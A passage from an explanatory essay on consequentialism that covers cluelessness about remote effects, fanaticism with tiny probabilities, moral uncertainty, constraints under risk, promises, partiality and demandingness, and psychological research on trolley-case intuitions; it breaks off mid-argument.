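Her main example is giving money for insecticide-treated nets, which protect young children from malaria. Saving children adds them and their descendants to the population, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) cites some studies that find the drop in births fully offsets the lives saved and others that find it only partly does. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good, since it puts more strain on nature but may produce more inventions. Donated nets might also weaken the pressure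 on governments to provide health care themselves. Arguments that the world has too many people and arguments that it has too few are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

This matters because the remote effects could be very large. Suppose a long future would contain 10^15 people with good lives, and a donation that saves one child also slightly changes the probability of that future. An error of one in a billion in estimating that change shifts the donation's expected value by a million lives, because 10^15 × 10^−9 = 10^6. The child's life could settle the matter only if the donor knew the change in probability to within 10^−15.

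Someone with exact credences can still settle on a number and calculate the expected totals from it. Greaves allows that this may be the right attitude. On the evidence-relative reading, however, the number must be the one her evidence supports, and it is hard to believe that the evidence about malaria nets supports any figure to fifteen decimal places.

### Using a set of probabilities

Imprecise probabilities represent less exact beliefs by a set of probability functions, containing every function that the agent's evidence leaves open. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues against the view that we should always settle on a single function.

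Suppose a donor can either buy nets or grant a wish for a critically ill child through the Make-A-Wish Foundation. One wish costs about $7,500 on average, and Mogensen cites a 2018 estimate of about $4,500 for saving a young child's life with nets. The table assumes, with invented probabilities, that her set contains two functions, that the nets save one child, and that the long future would contain 10^15 people:

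| Function | Change in the chance of a long future if she buys nets | Remote effect in expected lives | Child saved | Nets compared with the wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | +1 in a trillion | +1,000 | +1 | +1,001 |
| Pessimistic | −1 in a trillion | −1,000 | +1 | −999 |

If the two functions favour different acts, it may be indeterminate what the donor ought to do. Greaves finds this the most promising account of why such choices feel so uncomfortable. On this account, she has to act even though there is no definite fact about what she is permitted to do.

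Mogensen examines a more permissive answer, the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some other act has higher expected value on every function in the set. Under this rule, the donor may either buy nets or grant the wish. The same holds wherever remote effects are large and hard to judge, so the rule could permit almost everything. Mogensen claims only that nobody has a clearly better rule, not that this one is correct.

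The rule also has problems with much simpler choices. Suppose your probability that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains, and another pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it stays dry. Each bet has a negative expected value for some probability in that range, so the rule lets you decline both, even though taking both would guarantee you $5.

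Rules that are cautious about ambiguity give definite answers. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first implies fewer than 30 black balls and the second implies more than 30. A cautious person may have both preferences because she knows the exact odds of the bets she chooses.

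The simplest cautious rule ranks each act by its lowest expected value on any function in the set. In the charity case, this means acting on the function that gives the future as a whole the lowest expected value, since a single donation is too small to change which function that is. She should then buy nets if they help according to that function, and otherwise grant the wish. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

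The results of all these rules depend on which functions are in the set, and often on the most extreme ones. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that no sharp line separates the functions that belong in the set from those that don't. The permissive conclusion is therefore only as strong as the case for including the function on which nets do more harm than good, and Mogensen concedes that this case rests largely on intuition.

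Greaves also points out that complex cluelessness is everywhere. Choosing a degree, going to war and giving up caffeine all have good arguments on each side and no agreed way of weighing them. Most people accept this and use their judgement. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, notes that cluelessness may also threaten non-consequentialist theories, since any theory that gives consequences some weight has to estimate them.

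Joanna Burch-Brown argues in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) that we can have good reason to think certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and so good reason to follow strategies based on them. This seems right for effects we can observe repeatedly, but nobody has observed any policy's effects over ten thousand years.

### Possibilities nobody has considered

Even an agent who uses a set of probability functions needs a list of possible outcomes. Stone Age farmers wondering how their choices would affect the twenty-first century could not have listed carbon emissions or antibiotic resistance, because they lacked the concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unawareness. Someone who has the concepts can also be unaware of a possibility, either because she has never thought of it or because she has thought about it at length but forgets it when she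 has to choose.

Chloe could add an outcome called "something I haven't thought of" and give it a probability, but she would have no basis for giving it a welfare total. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson suggest that an agent can still follow norms that depend on what she is aware of, much as evidence-relative norms depend on her evidence. On the capacity-relative reading of the definition, she should plausibly also have considered anything a moment's thought would have brought to mind.

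### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

The expected-welfare definition can have troubling results even when the probabilities are known exactly. Suppose you can either save a billion people for certain or take a 1 in 10^100 chance of bringing 10^110 blissful lives into existence, and each blissful life counts as much as each life saved. The gamble has an expected value of 10^10 lives, ten times as many as the rescue would save. The definition therefore requires you to let a billion people die and take a gamble that will almost certainly fail.

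Philosophers call a ranking of options fanatical if, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however small, it places that probability of some larger finite benefit above the certain one. Ranking options by expected total welfare is fanatical because there is no upper limit on how much welfare an outcome could contain.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reach the same result by small steps. On your deathbed, you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the number of years by 10 if you accept a 0.1 per cent cut in the probability that the ticket works:

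| Trades | Years | Probability | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 | 3.7 × 10^999 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^−21 | about 2 × 10^49,978 |

Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 trades you will almost certainly die that night. If every trade is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. You can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting transitivity or by holding that at some point no increase in the benefit could make up for a tiny drop in its probability.

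Harsanyi's premises lead to a similar conclusion. Suppose you can either give a benefit of 1 to one person, picked at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them 1.01. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way, but the second option offers a larger benefit. The ex ante Pareto principle therefore favours the second option, even though that option will almost certainly help nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument alone doesn't establish full fanaticism, since someone who maximises average welfare with an upper limit on each person's welfare could accept the argument.

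### The price of avoiding fanaticism

The simplest response is to ignore very small probabilities, but the result then depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If we ignore anything below one in a thousand, we should still count a 1-in-500 risk of death. But if ten different accidents each account for a tenth of that risk, we could ignore every one of them. Small risks also add up. If three million people each impose an independent one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 95 per cent.

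The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we may ignore small probabilities because we live only once. Maximising expected value tends to work well over a long series of choices, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-trillion gamble to succeed. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that this argument is less convincing in ethics, where many agents' choices together determine how well the world goes. This reply helps only if agents take enough such gambles for some to succeed. At odds of 1 in 10^100, that would take far more agents than have ever lived on Earth.

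Another way to avoid this problem is to set an upper limit on utility. Suppose the utility of an outcome is n / (n + 1 billion), where n is the number of good lives ever lived. This approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a 1 in 10^100 chance of anything is worth almost nothing. However, 99 billion good lives have a utility of 0.99, so a guarantee of 99 billion is better than a 99 per cent chance of any larger number and a 1 per cent chance of none.

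A limit of this kind also makes our choices depend on people we can't affect. Suppose you can create a billion good lives for certain or take a 40 per cent chance of creating 10 billion. If nobody else has ever lived, the certain option is better, with a utility of 0.5 against about 0.36 for the gamble. If 9 billion good lives have already been lived, the gamble is better, raising expected utility by 0.02 against about 0.009 for the certain option. So you would need to study ancient history before deciding what to do for future people. Wilkinson considers this one of the strongest reasons to accept fanaticism, and *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a version of the argument against recent critics.

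Accepting fanaticism also causes problems. In one example, you toss a coin until it lands heads. You create 2 good lives if the first toss is heads, 4 if the first heads is on the second toss, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number of lives, so the expected number is infinite, but every actual result is finite. The gamble is therefore better than any result it could have. Whatever you got, you would give it up to play again, and you might even give something up to avoid learning the result. A person with such preferences can make a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another series available to her.

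A *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position, permissivism, which holds that a person's preferences can be incomplete and so neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

Wilkinson argues that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about tiny probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. This weakens the intuition against fanaticism, but it also gives us reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that a project has a 1 in 10^100 chance of success. If the true chance could just as easily be zero, or if the project could just as easily prevent those lives, the donor is clueless and can't make the fanatical calculation. Estimates like these are so unreliable that fanaticism should rarely decide real choices. But when the odds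 are known, the definition still requires us to take the gamble.

### Moral theories with enormous stakes

The same problem arises for people who are unsure which moral theory is true and choose by expected choiceworthiness. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot in a burning building. It can see a collapsed person in the room on the right. The room on the left is closed and has a 50 per cent chance of containing four people. The robot can attend to only one room. It gives utilitarianism a credence of 0.99 and a theory with a very strong duty to save people in plain danger a credence of 0.01:

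| Option | Utilitarianism | Duty theory | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it is 99 per cent confident in a theory that favours going left. With these scores, the duty theory would determine the choice unless the robot's credence in it fell below about 1 in 9,000.

Limiting the stakes doesn't solve this problem. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that some plausible theories, such as total utilitarianism, have no upper limit on the stakes. A version with a limit would be a rival theory, and anyone with some credence in the original would still have to take the original into account. The expected-welfare definition can therefore dominate other theories just as the duty theory dominates here. Even if a person thinks the definition is probably false,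 it could still determine most of her choices, because so many future lives may be at stake.

Szabo and colleagues suggest using the median score instead of the average. For each option, they arrange the theories' scores in order and take the one at the midpoint of the robot's credence. This gives −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot goes left. They prove that this method is never fanatical in their sense. But when there are only two theories, the median is always the score from the theory with more than half the credence. The method would therefore permit someone who is 51 per cent sure that animals don't matter to torture a million of them for a trivial benefit to one person.

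## Rights, promises and special relationships

The expected-welfare definition also conflicts with ordinary moral judgments when the odds are clear. In the best-known cases, maximising total welfare requires killing someone, breaking a promise, letting one's own child drown or giving away nearly everything one has.

### Killing one to save five

Five hospital patients will each die without a new organ. A healthy man has come in for routine tests, and his tissue matches theirs. A surgeon could save all five by killing him and using his organs, and there is no other way to save any of them. Killing him would leave four more people alive than sparing him would, so if every life is worth the same, the definition seems to require the surgeon to kill him.

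Most people think the operation would be terribly wrong. They accept a constraint against killing, which is a moral rule that forbids a type of act even when breaking the rule would prevent more acts of the same type.

The usual reply is that the surgeon has not counted the harm that would follow if the killing became known. Suppose a thousand people would then die because they were too frightened to go to hospital. The operation does more harm than good if the chance of discovery is above 0.4 per cent. Since she needs a team to help her, no sensible surgeon could be sure that the chance was lower. She should also consider how often people convinced that a murder was for the best have been right. In any realistic version of the case, the definition forbids the operation.

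Critics can rule this reply out by stipulating that the five will recover fully, that nobody will ever find out and that the surgeon knows all this. With no indirect effects left, the definition requires her to kill him.

Some consequentialists answer that a killing is worse than a death from disease. This already abandons the claim that only welfare matters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further versions of the case that the answer doesn't resolve. Suppose the five are dying because murderers attacked them. If the surgeon operates, there will be one killing instead of five, yet most people still think she shouldn't. A consequentialist could say that she should give more weight to killings she commits herself. But suppose she attacked the five herself. Operating would then reduce the number of people she kills from five to one. People's intuitions are less firm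 here, but anyone who still thinks the operation is wrong needs a reason other than minimising killings, whether everyone's or her own.

Rule consequentialists judge a rule by what would happen if people accepted it. A rule that let surgeons kill whenever they believed it would do the most good would be a bad one, because surgeons would make mistakes and patients would stay away. But this surgeon is not making a mistake, and she could say that she would let anyone else break the usual rule in the rare cases where they know for certain that it is for the best.

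Defenders who take the remaining option, accepting the verdict, argue that our intuitions about killing developed in normal situations and are unreliable in one this strange. They can also use Harsanyi's idea of choosing without knowing who you will be. If the six patients didn't know which of them was healthy, each would have a five in six chance of surviving if the surgeon operates and a one in six chance if she doesn't, so all six would want her to operate. This shows that the operation treats the six impartially. But the healthy man does know who he is and has agreed to nothing, and critics think the surgeon owes him more than impartiality.

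Critics of the definition also face difficulties. Most people would allow a bystander to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, so they don't object to every way of sacrificing one person for five. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* examines whether attacking someone really differs morally from harming her as a side effect, apart from the usually very different odds of harm and benefit. Many people also think it is wrong to kill one person to save five but right to kill one to save a million, and any particular threshold between them is hard to justify. The definition avoids this problem by allowing someone to kill one person to save two, but many people will find that worse than an arbitrary threshold.

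### Constraints under risk

An absolute constraint holds whatever the consequences. Someone who accepts such a constraint against killing innocent people still needs to know what to do when an act might kill one. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three answers. If no risk is acceptable, she can't drive a friend to the airport, because she might hit a pedestrian. If the constraint applies only when she is certain the act will kill, it will almost never apply. Or she could set a limit, such as 10 per cent, above which no benefit can justify the risk.

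Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for such limits. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier. You may kill a skier who is doing this deliberately, but never one who doesn't know what he is doing. Suppose each skier has a 6 per cent chance of being innocent in this way, independently of the other. Each shot is within the 10 per cent limit, so you may fire it. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is

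1 − 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.1164

or 11.64 per cent, so you may not shoot both. Judging each shot separately doesn't solve the problem. If you had one bullet and could kill both skiers with it, that single shot would be forbidden, while two shots with the same result would be allowed.

One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, applies the limit to each possible victim separately. Neither skier faces more than a 6 per cent risk of being wrongly killed, so you may shoot both, however many bullets you use. This reply also permits criminal courts. Suppose each person a court convicts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent. If the limit applied to the total risk of punishing an innocent person, that risk would reach 10 per cent after 1,054 convictions and the courts would have to close.

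But counting risk per person has absurd results when an agent can spread the risk. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a non-combatant. The soldier could also end it by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, and killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10 per cent chance of dying, so the per-person limit forbids shooting the brother but allows destroying a city. The original problem also returns when two acts each impose a 6 per cent risk on the same person.

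These difficulties disappear if a large enough benefit can outweigh the constraint. Suppose killing an innocent person is as bad as 100 ordinary deaths. A 6 per cent chance of doing so then counts as 6 deaths. Shooting one skier would prevent 10 deaths, so you may shoot. Shooting both counts as 12 deaths and would prevent 20, whether you use one bullet or two, so you may shoot both. If killing an innocent person is instead as bad as 1,000 deaths, shooting one skier counts as 60 deaths and shooting both counts as 120, so you may not shoot either.

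The skier case is therefore a reason to reject absolute constraints, but not constraints altogether. On either weighting, the surgeon must not kill her patient to save five others.

### A promise to a dying friend

A promise obliges someone because of something she did in the past, but under the definition only the effects of keeping or breaking it matter.

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) imagines promising a dying friend on a desert island that the friend's fortune will go to a jockey club. After being rescued, Smart realises that a hospital could do more good with the money. Utilitarians usually point out that breaking promises weakens trust, but nobody else knows about this one. Smart thinks he ought to give the money to the hospital, though he admits that lying about his friend's wishes would make him uncomfortable and that in practice he would probably keep his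 word. He adds that if others found out, they would be right to condemn him, because condemning promise-breakers does good even when breaking the promise also did good.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams, Smart asks whether anyone could object to breaking the promise without being heartless, when the hospital could have saved people with painful tumours. But the force of his example depends on how much good the hospital can do. Most people who think promises matter in themselves also think that something important enough can justify breaking them.

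The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross used an example with a much smaller gain. In the version in *Ross, William David (1877-1971)*, Ted has promised to help Ed with his harvest, which would produce 1,000 units of good. He could produce 1,001 by instead helping Belinda, to whom he has promised nothing. The definition requires him to help Belinda, but Ed could object without being heartless.

Ross's totals are meant to include effects such as Ed's disappointment already, so anyone who accepts his numbers can't reply that the disappointment would outweigh one extra unit, though in real life it easily would. On a desire theory of welfare, the friend on the island might also lose something if his wish goes unfulfilled after his death. But he would lose just as much if Smart had merely overheard the wish, so this loss can't explain what the promise adds.

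In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an act that falls under it. He suggested that promising would be much less useful if its rules let people break their word whenever that was best on the whole (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2009). Utility therefore justifies the practice, but people can't appeal to utility when deciding whether to keep a particular promise.

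Smart answers by comparing moral rules to a nautical almanac, which saves sailors long calculations. If the almanac were right only 99 per cent of the time, a navigator who had done the full calculation and was sure of the result would be foolish to follow the almanac instead. A defender of Rawls can reply that promising is not a way to avoid calculation, and that someone who keeps open the option of doing whatever seems best has not really promised anything. That seems right about what promising is, but Smart could agree and still ask why he should keep a promise when breaking it would do more good.

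### Saving one's own child

Suppose Ana's baby and a stranger's child fall off a ferry, and Ana can reach only one of them. Her baby's future would contain 1,000 units of welfare and the other child's 1,001, and both families would grieve equally. The definition requires her to save the stranger's child, which almost everyone would think monstrous. Williams objected that a man who stops to calculate before saving his drowning wife rather than a stranger has "one thought too many".

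The definition doesn't require Ana to calculate. Children do better with parents who would jump in for them without thinking, so she should want to be such a parent. If she saves her own baby, a defender of the definition can say that, like Railton's Juan, she has acted wrongly but is not to blame. This answers Williams's point about calculating, but it still implies that saving her own baby was wrong.

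Frank Jackson suggested that people may do more good by looking after those close to them, because they know better how to help those people. This can justify much of ordinary parenting. It doesn't apply to the ferry case, because Ana knows that either child will drown if she leaves it in the water.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* contains a better argument against partiality. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a child, and each child faces two losses, of 4 and 5 units. Each parent can prevent either the loss of 4 to their own child or the loss of 5 to the other's. If both count their own child's welfare double, each helps their own child, because 8 is more than 5, and both children lose 5. If both were impartial, each child would lose only 4. Parents who favour their own children can therefore leave them worse off than impartial parents would. The argument doesn't depend on indirect effects,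 but it applies only when parents can help each other's children, so it gives Ana no reason to save the stranger's child when nobody can save hers.

Most people also accept limits on partiality. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, a parent may hope that a rescuer will save the group that includes her daughter and still accept that he ought to save a larger group instead.

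### How much to give away

Suppose Chloe wants a $100 pair of shoes, although her old ones would do. A 2018 estimate put the cost of saving a child's life with malaria nets at about $4,500. At that rate, $100 saves about one forty-fifth of a life on average, which is worth far more than the shoes, and the same is true of her next $100.

Suppose an extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income. Chloe has $50,000 a year, and very many people live on $1,000. To maximise welfare, she should keep giving until she is as poor as they are. If overheads use up a fifth of each dollar, she can stop at $1,250, where a dollar does as much good for her as the remaining 80 cents would do for them.

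She may need more than this to stay healthy and keep earning. If her giving does the most good over her lifetime when she keeps $20,000 a year, the definition requires her to give 60 per cent of her income. If we assume that poverty would affect neither her work nor her willingness to give, it again requires her to give all but $1,250.

Philosophers such as Peter Singer accept that morality is very demanding, which implies that much of what most people do is wrong. That conclusion seems easier to accept than killing the patient. Many people already suspect that they should give much more than they do, and if Chloe buys the shoes, someone who needs the money far more than she does goes without it.

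Other utilitarians make the theory less demanding. Mill held that an act is wrong only if the person who does it is liable to punishment for it, and punishing people for buying shoes might not do any good. Others drop the requirement to maximise, and say either that people need only do enough good or only that giving more would be better. All these views give up part of the expected-welfare definition.

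### Turning other theories into maximising theories

Several of the replies above keep maximising but change what the agent should maximise. Philosophers call this consequentialising. The standard method is to take any moral theory, rank the outcomes of the acts it permits above those of the acts it forbids, and tell people to bring about the highest-ranked outcome available. This works because an outcome can include the act itself, as when the function f in the general scheme gave every lie a score of −1.

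To include constraints, f must also depend on who is choosing. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise only by breaking one himself. If broken promises are simply bad, two are worse than one, and Abe should break his. To forbid this, f must give extra weight to Abe's promises when Abe is choosing and to Bert's when Bert is choosing, so each agent has a different function to maximise.

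| Case | What the definition requires | What f could include to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon | Kill the patient | A large penalty for killing someone by this act |
| Ted's harvest | Help Belinda | A penalty for breaking one's own promise |
| The drowning children | Save the stranger's child | Extra weight for one's own child |
| The shoes | Give the money away | Extra weight for one's own welfare |

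The last change goes too far, because it could make it wrong for Chloe to give the money away. One proposed solution ranks acts in two ways, by the welfare of other people and by a total that counts your own welfare ten times. An act is permissible unless some alternative is better on both rankings. Suppose you have two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Keeping the pills scores 0 for others and 10 on the weighted total, and giving them away scores 2 on both. Neither option is better on both rankings, so you may do either, although the choice of ten as the weight is arbitrary.

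Some moral theories can't be expressed as maximising a numerical value. If a theory ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, no assignment of numbers fits it. Nor does any fit a theory on which all of a person's options can be wrong, since at least one option must have the highest score and so be permissible. A deontologist might also think that recklessly endangering someone wrongs them even if they come to no harm. Expected utility theory can't capture this, because it doesn't let the value of an outcome depend on how likely a worse one was.

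Even when a theory reaches the right verdicts by counting wrongs such as promise-breaking as bad outcomes, it may get the explanation backwards. Ross thought that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking them is wrong. Christopher Howard similarly argues that the reason not to kill someone comes from the victim's own value, not from the would-be killer's preference for not killing. Douglas Portmore replies that respect for the victim can justify that preference.

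People can also translate theories in the other direction. On one interpretation of Kant, an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. If we add that an act shows this respect exactly when it maximises pleasure, Bentham's utilitarianism becomes a version of Kantianism. This would not persuade anyone that Bentham was a Kantian, and restating a theory as a rule to maximise something is no better evidence that its supporters are consequentialists.

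We therefore learn very little about a theory from the fact that it maximises something. The surgeon maximises f by leaving the patient alone if f counts killing him as 100 deaths, and by killing him if f counts only welfare. The expected-welfare definition is distinctive because its f is the plain sum of everyone's welfare, regardless of who is choosing or what kind of act it is.

Harsanyi's theorem supports only part of this claim, because it concerns which outcomes and gambles are better overall. A deontologist can accept all his premises, agree that it is better for five people to live than for one, and still deny that the surgeon may kill one person to save the five.

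## Whether moral intuitions count as evidence

If the surgeon knows that nobody will ever find out, the definition requires her to kill her patient, but most people are sure that she must not. Their judgment is a moral intuition, meaning it seems true to them even though they haven't inferred it from a theory. Supporters of the definition could amend it, for instance by adding a constraint against killing, or they could keep it and dismiss the intuition as a mistake. They could also let the theory and their intuitions correct each other.

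John Rawls described this last method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its goal reflective equilibrium. We start with our considered judgments, the ones we make calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain. We then look for principles that account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, we revise whichever seems less credible on reflection, and check how this affects our other beliefs. Someone may be sure that eating hens from cramped cages is fine and that causing great suffering for a small pleasure is wrong. If she finds no relevant difference between the hens' suffering and any other, she may give up the first judgment. In the "wide" version, she also has to consider rival theories and the arguments for them.

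Reflective equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good result, since a slave owner's principles and judgments might fit together perfectly. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that the method may only reshuffle our prejudices. Peter Singer objected in 1974 that a moral theory need not fit our judgments the way a scientific theory must fit the data, because those judgments may be left over from discarded religions or from customs that suited a different kind of society.

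But Singer also has to start from something that seems true, so he needs a way to tell which intuitions deserve trust. One test is whether we would have the intuition even if it were false. Suppose Chloe thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. She also thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that people would feel it was wrong if it was, and a 30 per cent chance if it wasn't. By Bayes' theorem, the fact that they do feel it raises her credence that it is wrong to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. If she then learns that evolution would have given people this feeling with a probability of 90 per cent either way, her credence should fall back to 50 per cent. Philosophers call this debunking an intuition, and it removes her evidence that the killing is wrong without giving her any evidence that it isn't.

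### Trolley cases in a brain scanner

Most psychological research on these intuitions uses a pair of imaginary cases. In one, you can flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the other, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. If there are no further effects, the definition requires you to sacrifice the one person in both cases, as it does in the surgeon case. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the stranger.

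The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene suspected that emotion explained the difference. He and four colleagues ran two experiments, reported in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, 2001). In each, nine people judged 60 dilemmas while a scanner recorded their brain activity. "Personal" moral dilemmas included pushing the stranger and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. "Impersonal" ones included diverting the trolley and keeping money from a lost wallet. Other dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to take a bus or a train.

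Brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas than during the others, and some areas linked to working memory were less active. In the second experiment, people took longer to call a personal violation appropriate than inappropriate, but their response times did not differ significantly in this way for the other dilemmas. Greene and his co-authors concluded that people who approved of pushing had to overcome an emotional response.

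Greene developed these findings into a dual-process theory of moral judgment, in which automatic emotional responses lead people to typically deontological judgments, such as refusing to push, while slower, controlled reasoning leads them to typically utilitarian ones. Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*. They had 82 students read dilemmas as the text scrolled across a screen. In one condition, the students also had to watch a stream of digits and press a key whenever a 5 appeared. This second task slowed their utilitarian judgments but not their other judgments.

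However, Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the extra task did not change how often people gave the utilitarian answer. McGuire and colleagues also reanalysed the 2001 timing data and found that the predicted pattern disappeared when they excluded a few dilemmas in which more than 95 per cent of people rejected the proposed act. Greene replied that the dual-process theory doesn't depend on the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas.

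### Whether utilitarian answers need deliberation

In *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys (2018) asked people to answer each dilemma twice, first as quickly as they could and then after thinking about it. If utilitarian answers come from reasoning that overrides an emotional response, people should often start with the deontological answer and then switch. According to Quinlan and Cohen's figures, this happened in only about 11 per cent of cases. In about 74 per cent, both answers were utilitarian, and in 10 per cent both were deontological. Nearly nine in ten final utilitarian answers had therefore been utilitarian from the start.

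Other researchers have tried to change how carefully people think. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, by Tinghög and colleagues, compared 543 people who answered under time pressure with 559 who had to wait before answering. The first group gave utilitarian answers 48.6 per cent of the time and the second 45.3 per cent. The difference is not significant, and it goes slightly against the theory.

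Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies of this kind, with 14,003 participants. More deliberation was associated with more utilitarian judgments, but the effect was only 0.06 standard deviations and narrowly missed statistical significance. Rehren also found signs that small studies were less likely to be published if their results went against the theory. One standard correction for this reduced the estimate to −0.02. The effect was significant but still small, at 0.11, in studies where researchers had confirmed that they changed how people were thinking.

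Recent work also suggests that reflection can favour moral norms over consequences. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepted that De Neys had made a compelling case that these dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks there are two processes, one emotional and one rational, mainly because of studies of people with brain damage. In one study, six patients with damage to a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in emotion were more willing than other people to endorse acts like pushing the stranger. This supports the claim that emotion is part of why people usually reject such acts.

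Quinlan and Cohen's more basic objection is that researchers infer how people reasoned from what they chose. If half the participants approve of pushing, half may have reasoned as utilitarians, or everyone may have answered at random. The dilemmas may not even present the intended choice. Five professional philosophers examined a set adapted from Greene's and judged that fewer than half involved a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

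Imaginary cases may also be a poor guide to real ones. Quinlan and Cohen describe an experiment in which people believed that five mice were about to get an electric shock, and that pressing a button would shock a single mouse instead. Sixteen per cent did not press the button, while 34 per cent of people who only read about the situation said they would not press it.

None of this settles which answers are correct. Even if careful thought did make people more utilitarian, it would be a fallacy to assume that their answers were right just because they were deliberate, as De Neys (2020) warns in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*. But the evidence does count against a popular defence of defining morality as maximising welfare, the claim that people reject the definition's verdicts only because they haven't thought hard enough.

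### Concern for everyone and willingness to harm

Approving of pushing the stranger is also weak evidence that someone is a utilitarian. Several studies found that people with psychopathic traits, who tend to have little concern for others, were more likely to approve. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) explained this in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* by separating two parts of utilitarianism. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's welfare, even at a high cost to oneself. Instrumental harm is willingness to harm some people for the greater good.

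The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern impartial beneficence, such as the statement that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one. Four concern instrumental harm, such as the statement that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if necessary to stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

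Kahane and colleagues began with 77 statements and used the answers of 960 people to choose the final nine. They then gave the scale to another 282 people. Scores on the two parts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04 in the first group and 0.14 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two parts also went with different traits in the second group:

| Correlation with | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
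|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Psychopathic traits | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Share of an imaginary bonus given to charity | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Agreement with an explicit statement of utilitarianism | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Enjoyment of effortful thinking was not related to either part of the scale. Only about one person in twenty averaged 5 or more on the whole scale.

Among 81 people who worked on or studied moral philosophy, more than half of them graduate students, the correlation between the two parts was 0.75. It was about as high for the graduate students as for their seniors, so the link doesn't seem to take a long career to develop. A philosopher who accepts utilitarianism can see that it implies both parts. Someone without a theory can easily believe both that strangers matter as much as friends and that nobody may torture an innocent person.

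Intuitions therefore support one part of the definition and oppose another. A defender can appeal to many people's sympathy for impartial concern, but this sympathy is not evidence that the surgeon may kill her patient. The defender also cannot assume that people who would allow the killing understand morality better than everyone else, since many of them show no special concern for the greater good.

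### Force, distance and moral relevance

In their 2001 paper, Greene and his co-authors said that their conclusion was descriptive and that they had not shown any act to be right or wrong. Greene and Singer later used the findings in a moral argument. For most of human history, Singer observed, people could kill each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. It makes sense that we evolved a strong aversion to this kind of violence and have no such reaction to a switch. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

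- We object to pushing the stranger, but not to diverting the trolley, because pushing is close-up and physical.
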